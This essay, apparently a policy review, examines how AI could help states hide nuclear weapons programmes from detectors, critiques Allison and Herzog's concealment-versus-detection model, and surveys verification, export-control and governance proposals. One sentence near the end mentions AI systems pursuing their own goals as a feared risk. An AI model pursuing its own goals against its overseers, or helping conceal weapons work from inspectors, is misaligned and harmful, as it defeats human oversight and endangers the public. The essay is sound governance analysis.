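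The ten-year limit flatters the upgrades. The article reports that with slow growth, concealment never overtakes the upgraded detectors. By its own formulas it does, after about 10.3 years, just outside the period studied. It has to happen eventually, because concealment is heading for 120 and detection stops at 82. Over fifteen years the upgrades would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts from about 0.39 to 0.21, a cut of nearly half instead of 98 per cent. (This supposes that nobody improves the detectors again after year 6, which is too gloomy.)

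Other figures in the article don't follow from the formulas either. It reports that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk under fast growth, but the formula gives a reduction of about 6 per cent. It gives 1.44 for opportunism, but the formula gives a figure closer to 1.34. Neither discrepancy changes the order of the scenarios, but the first matters for policy because it makes a small improvement in the floor look much more effective than the formula implies.

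In the model, detectors also get only one chance to catch each attempt, although a real programme takes years and can be exposed in any of them. If a five-year programme had an independent 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the total chance of discovery would be 41 per cent. Even if an attempt escapes detection, it may still fail.

### Whether states can use what they acquire

The main objection to the argument starts from the fact that many attempts fail. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects new technology to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that a state that acquires a technology must still put it to use, fit it into a large, complicated programme and cope with other countries' responses. Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, meaning that people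 learn it by practice and can't fully write it down.

Montgomery's main example is the Khan network, which ought to be the best case for the opposite view. Khan stole enrichment designs from Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the plans were incomplete, didn't explain the designers' choices, and described a machine Urenco had already abandoned. He cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to get its version working, whereas countries that developed simpler machines themselves took two years on average.

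The network's customers also ordered the same parts, so intelligence agencies could trace the orders. American and British agencies knew about the shipments to Libya by 2000, and in 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying parts to be intercepted. North Korea had more success because it learned to make centrifuges itself, but Khan contributed little to its first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium.

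The history supports Montgomery's claim that blueprints are not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because engineers can ask a model questions. A model that helped an engineer work out why a machine kept failing would supply some of what Khan's customers lacked. Allison and Herzog make roughly this reply. They add that AI is already widely used commercially, so most states will have people who know how to work with it. They point to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military drone force.

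The Ukrainian example gives the argument only limited support. The hobbyists already had the practical skill, and flying a drone in a war is quite close to flying one in a race. They could also crash a cheap drone and try again the next day. A team building an enrichment plant gets slower and much more expensive feedback. Better advice also can't remove all the physical evidence. Montgomery points out that a plant with 3D-printed machines would give off as much heat as one built conventionally, and heat probably led analysts to a secret North Korean site.

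Herzog is also cautious about using AI to find secret weapons programmes. He cites a trial in which machine learning searched news articles for signs of them and missed known cases.

Both sides agree that detection tends to improve after a shock. Montgomery thinks this makes the system roughly self-correcting, whereas Allison and Herzog fear that the correction will come too late. Their formulas can give a rough estimate of how much Montgomery's objection would change the results. If a state needs three years to absorb AI before its ability to conceal a programme starts to grow, and that growth is then fast, the expected number of undetected attempts falls from 0.40 to about 0.26. The upgraded detectors would still lower it only to about 0.24, so a slow start would reduce the danger without making late upgrades much more useful.

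### Seven months or 3.6

The fast scenario depends on the seven-month doubling time. Allison and Herzog call this "Ray's Law" and give no source for it, but it matches an early estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

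Progress has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

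Using 3.6 months in the nuclear model makes little difference. Concealment would take the lead in about the seventh month, before the first upgrade, and the expected number of undetected attempts without opportunism would rise from 0.40 to about 0.43. Even if concealment led for the full ten years, the number would be only 0.45.

But METR's figure doesn't measure the ability to build or hide a weapon, and treating it as if it did leads to an absurd result. The time horizon grew from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, which is nearly five doublings. In the model, the ability to hide a programme can double only about two and a half times before it reaches its ceiling. If both doubled at the same rate, secret bomb programmes in the model would already be about as easy to hide as they could ever become.

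METR's tasks also favour what AI does best. Software is quick to test and a computer can often check the answer, so it is easier to train models to do well on it. The models did worse on tasks that needed more judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A secret weapons programme would need that kind of judgement, along with scarce material, manual skill and a workforce that keeps quiet for years. A software test measures none of these, so it can't show whether the nuclear race is running at the slow, moderate or fast speed.

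## What Herzog proposes for AI, and how far the nuclear model carries over

Allison and Herzog modelled different rates at which AI could make weapons programmes easier to hide, and found that better detectors couldn't keep up with the fastest. They conclude that in that case governments would gain more from controlling the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb, than from buying more detectors. Herzog's 2026 essays are partly about how governments might begin to control that spread.

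### Starting before there is anything to count

Shaw and colleagues argue that AI's most important effects may appear in the systems it changes rather than in objects that a treaty could count or ban. They write that a model's danger depends less on the model itself than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions people let it influence.

Shaw and colleagues draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who studied why states manage to restrain some technologies and not others. Agreement is harder when a technology's military uses look much like its civilian ones, and when it is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to see more to tell similar uses apart, and when the technology is so widespread, seeing more exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. An inspector can count missiles at a base without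 learning much else, but one who has to find out what an AI model is for may need to read its training data and its users' requests. Shaw and colleagues say AI has both properties "in spades".

Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* contrasts this with a fairly straightforward line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which the IAEA has long experience of policing. The line is less clear than that, since an enrichment plant can serve either purpose. But inspectors can at least measure how much uranium enters and leaves the plant, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for what users learn from a model.

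Shaw and colleagues see these difficulties as a reason to start arms control for AI sooner rather than give up on it. Restraint becomes much harder once a company has released a capability and nuclear planners or biologists have come to depend on it. Companies also have to take part, because they make many of the decisive choices, often before regulators understand them.

The existing forums have made little progress. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft final document, and then failed to agree on a final version. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective means of verification. International summits on AI safety have moved faster, but Shaw and colleagues complain that they cover so much that nuclear and biological weapons can be overlooked.

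AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the whole approach. It argues that AI is not itself a weapon and is only one of several things that make weapons easier to build. Having more people with physics doctorates also makes weapons easier to build, but governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. The article also argues that it is harder to keep others from obtaining AI than nuclear technology.

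This is a good argument against rationing AI like plutonium. It has less force against the proposal by Shaw and colleagues that developers, governments and weapons experts agree on precautions for particular dangers. The comparison with doctorates also leaves out speed and scale. A country needs years to train a physicist, who can then work on one project at a time, whereas a company can give millions of people access to a new model in a day.

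### The Asilomar conference and its principles

Herzog's center tried to bring these groups together at "Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares", a conference in Pacific Grove, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026. More than 100 people came from universities, think tanks, governments, American national laboratories and the AI industry. The organisers thought that debate about AI had split between fear of human extinction and fear of a "bomb in a cave", meaning a weapon built by terrorists or a technically weak state with a chatbot's help. They were more interested in the risks between these two, such as AI helping a technically advanced state past the last obstacles to a bomb, or convincing a leader in a crisis that there was a brief chance to strike first.

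Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) published the seven resulting principles on 18 June in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Three require AI to protect human survival, leave decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, and not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities. Another three require AI governance to strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability, include the whole world, and draw on AI developers, who must help to anticipate risks.

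The remaining principle requires "AI-enhanced monitoring and verification" to be responsible and ethical. It covers AI as a tool for inspectors and includes no method for inspecting AI. Shaw and colleagues suggest, for example, that software could help analysts notice changes in satellite pictures of a sensitive site, or combine weak clues from purchases, orders for biological materials and laboratories that customers operate remotely. A "digital twin", a computer model of a real plant, could help inspectors decide what to ask before they arrive. People would still make the judgement, as they do under the test ban.

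One reason to keep them in charge is statistical. Suppose software examined 10,000 industrial sites, five of which hid weapons work, and flagged 90 per cent of those five and 1 per cent of the rest. It would raise about 104 alarms, of which only four or five would be real. A government that treated each alarm as proof would make about a hundred false accusations. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem.

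The principle on human control has met the most direct scepticism. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks international limits on AI in nuclear weapons are unlikely, because verifying them would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. He is probably right, since the software would sit inside the command systems that nuclear powers guard most closely, and a government could change it after the inspectors left. Governments can still promise human control without any checks, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side also has its own reason to keep such a promise, since no leader wants to lose control of the arsenal. Lin puts more hope in what each country does to reduce the risks from its own use of AI.

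The conference took its name and some of its ambition from a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, while the risks were still unclear. They had already paused some experiments, and they agreed on precautions for resuming them. But the American government paid for much of the research, and in 1976 its National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants. AI companies spend investors' money and compete for customers, so no funder controls their research in the same way. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge the difference in incentives when they write that the technology rewards speed.

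A company can restrict access to a model on its own, but the restriction may not last. Herzog and colleagues open their article with Anthropic's decision on 7 April, the day before the conference, to restrict access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. This restraint before release is close to what the organisers want. On 9 June, however, Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay was useful because it gave selected organisations about two months to secure their software, but it depended on one company's judgement, and no rule obliged its competitors to wait.

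Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and some states have endorsed continuing the process. Supporting another meeting is much easier than accepting a limit on a product, and they admit that many firms and investors don't yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. They plan a second conference for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. They want it to include more sceptics and people from outside the rich Western countries, since rules written mainly by powerful states and their best-funded companies would lack legitimacy.

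Herzog's other 2026 essay, *From Proliferation to Restraint*, describes its approach to AI and weapons of mass destruction as "process-based". The term also suits Asilomar, where the organisers have started a series of meetings with no draft treaty under discussion.

### Verification that can change with the technology

The 2025 article with Allison is more useful on institutions. It proposes ways to find secret nuclear programmes, several of which could apply to other agreements. Allison and Herzog start from the economics. A handful of states have always paid for verification that benefits everyone. Detectors remain expensive and custom-built, while general-purpose AI makes expertise available for the price of consumer electronics, so the cost of hiding a programme falls faster than the cost of finding one.

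Treaties make this worse when their text prescribes verification methods. Allison and Herzog argue that verification agencies should operate "more like startups than bureaucracies". They want future agreements to include clauses that allow updates, or to set up standing technical bodies that can revise the methods. Under existing rules, the IAEA could regularly review whether to adopt new techniques, such as software that flags anomalies or the sampling of air, water and soil over wide areas. Groups of willing states could try new tools first and share what they learned.

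The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can be designed to change, but that the change may be slow. In November 2019, its members used a simplified procedure for technical amendments to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals, 20 months after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons on software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which means they would double between five and six times in 20 months.

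A faster procedure would meet political resistance. Legislators who ratify a treaty want to know which inspections they are accepting, and a technical body that could later demand entry to new kinds of building would alarm them. The treaty could let the body replace one sensor or method of analysis with another, but leave any wider right of access to the member states. That would help with obsolete equipment but do little about a new way to cheat that inspectors could only find by visiting places they didn't already have access to.

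Allison and Herzog also propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative. It would bring together governments and their national technical means, bodies such as the IAEA and the CTBTO, and technology companies. It could offer prizes and grants for inspection tools, develop sensors with private firms, and get promising equipment into use without the usual delays. A permanent team would look for new routes to a bomb, and its findings would guide the next upgrades. The initiative's main purpose is speed, which follows fairly directly from the article's model, where early upgrades matter more than large ones.

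Companies would be partners in this work as well as subjects of regulation. There are strong reasons to include them, since they know their models better than any inspectorate does and have engineers that governments can't match. But a company that helps to design the checks has an interest in checks that don't slow its sales. This conflict of interest is less serious under the test ban because, although a host country operates its own stations, other countries' stations would usually record the same explosion. A company may be the only source of information about its own model.

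The article comes closest to proposing limits on AI itself when it discusses the spread of models. Allison and Herzog want the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to cover open-weight models that a user could adapt for weapons work. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it run, so anyone can copy and modify it. Allison and Herzog also suggest building safeguards into products, for example by watermarking AI output and making manufacturing machines keep auditable records.

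Export controls work best on goods customs officers can stop. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so controls have to apply before it is published. China, whose companies publish many open-weight models, doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Allison and Herzog say little about how one government would confirm that another was enforcing such controls. They also set aside the possibility that AI systems will pursue their own goals, which many advocates of an AI treaty fear most.

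### A six-month pilot with China

Herzog's most specific and most modest proposal is a six-month American-Chinese pilot, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists among his work. It would test only whether AI can help protect civilian nuclear sites.

The subject is well chosen because neither Beijing nor Washington wants terrorists to obtain nuclear material, wherever it comes from, and a civilian plant holds fewer secrets than a missile base. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), notes that cooperation was most likely on technical questions and preventing incidents. Perry World House thinks agreements about AI may have better prospects in the nuclear field than elsewhere, and has begun a project to find measures that both governments might accept.

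There is also a precedent in Beijing, where the two countries built a centre that trains staff to protect nuclear material, as Thorpe describes in a piece for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to build it in January 2011, and it opened in 2016. A pilot wouldn't need a new building, but cooperation can take years even when both presidents support it.

Lin's criteria for a low-risk use of AI suggest what a sensible test would look like. The stakes should be limited, people should have time to review the output, and there should be a clear way to judge success. Software that watches a fence and calls a guard could meet all three criteria. Real thefts are too rare to judge the software by in six months, so the two sides would have to stage break-ins and count how many it caught and how many false alarms it raised. They would also have to decide how much to tell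 each other about the failures, because a list of break-ins the software missed would help a thief.

Even a very good result from the pilot would be little help in judging whether an agreement on AI could be verified. Both governments would want the guards in the pilot to succeed, but verification has to work even when one government may be hiding something from the other. The pilot could still introduce Chinese and American specialists to one another and give them practice in agreeing on a test. Herzog once had a similar hope for scientific cooperation on the test ban, but that cooperation has not won over the holdouts.

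### The test ban beside an agreement on AI

The table compares five features of the test ban with what an agreement limiting AI would need. Comparisons marked "Inference" follow from how the test ban works and are not claims by Herzog or any other author named here.

| Feature of the test ban | What an AI agreement would need | Does it exist? | Whose point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical signal that travels across borders | A sign of the banned activity that outsiders can detect | In part: large data centres are visible, but what their chips compute is not | Asialink on the difficulty of counting algorithms; Mauricio Baker on chips |
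| Shared sensors whose data go to every member | A common source of data on chips, training or use | No | Inference |
| National judgement of the evidence | Experts in many governments who can assess AI evidence for themselves | In a few countries | Inference, from Herzog's case for national data centres |
| Inspection by vote | A council that can order a search, and inspectors who can protect secrets | No | Inference |
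| Building the system before the treaty is in force | Tools, trained people and a forum before there is an agreement | A forum has begun; no monitoring network has | Herzog on starting early; Baker on building an incomplete system |

Baker's 2023 report on what nuclear verification can teach about AI treaties gave the most hopeful answer on the physical signal. Developing the most advanced models takes thousands of highly specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on this kind of development need not be harder than problems that nuclear arms control had already managed. The preparation would include secure and affordable ways to check what the chips had been used for without exposing their owner's secrets, which would address the problem that Vaynman and Volpe identified.

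Tracking chips would help verify some agreements much more than others. If states agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, knowing where the chips were would give inspectors a good starting point. But Allison and Herzog are mainly worried about a government that uses AI to build or hide a nuclear weapon. That government could adapt an open-weight model trained by someone else and run it in a closed laboratory on far fewer chips than training required. A network that monitored the largest data centres would probably miss this, and inspectors would still have to look for the uranium.

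The voting rule would be difficult to copy for AI. Council members voting under the test ban would have a seismic record indicating where and when a suspected explosion took place. Evidence about AI might be a leaked document or an unexplained rise in a data centre's electricity use, which an accused government could easily explain away. Countries without their own experts would then have to trust the American or Chinese government or the companies, or else abstain, and under the test ban's rule an abstention counts against approving a search.

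The best support for Herzog's advice to start early is the test ban's history, since the CTBTO built most of its network without a treaty in force. But its engineers had a finished treaty text that listed every station and specified what they had to detect. Anyone who builds a monitoring system for AI today has to guess what states will eventually agree to limit. Baker suggested building a partial system anyway, with enough legal authority and precedent that governments could close the gaps quickly once they wanted to.
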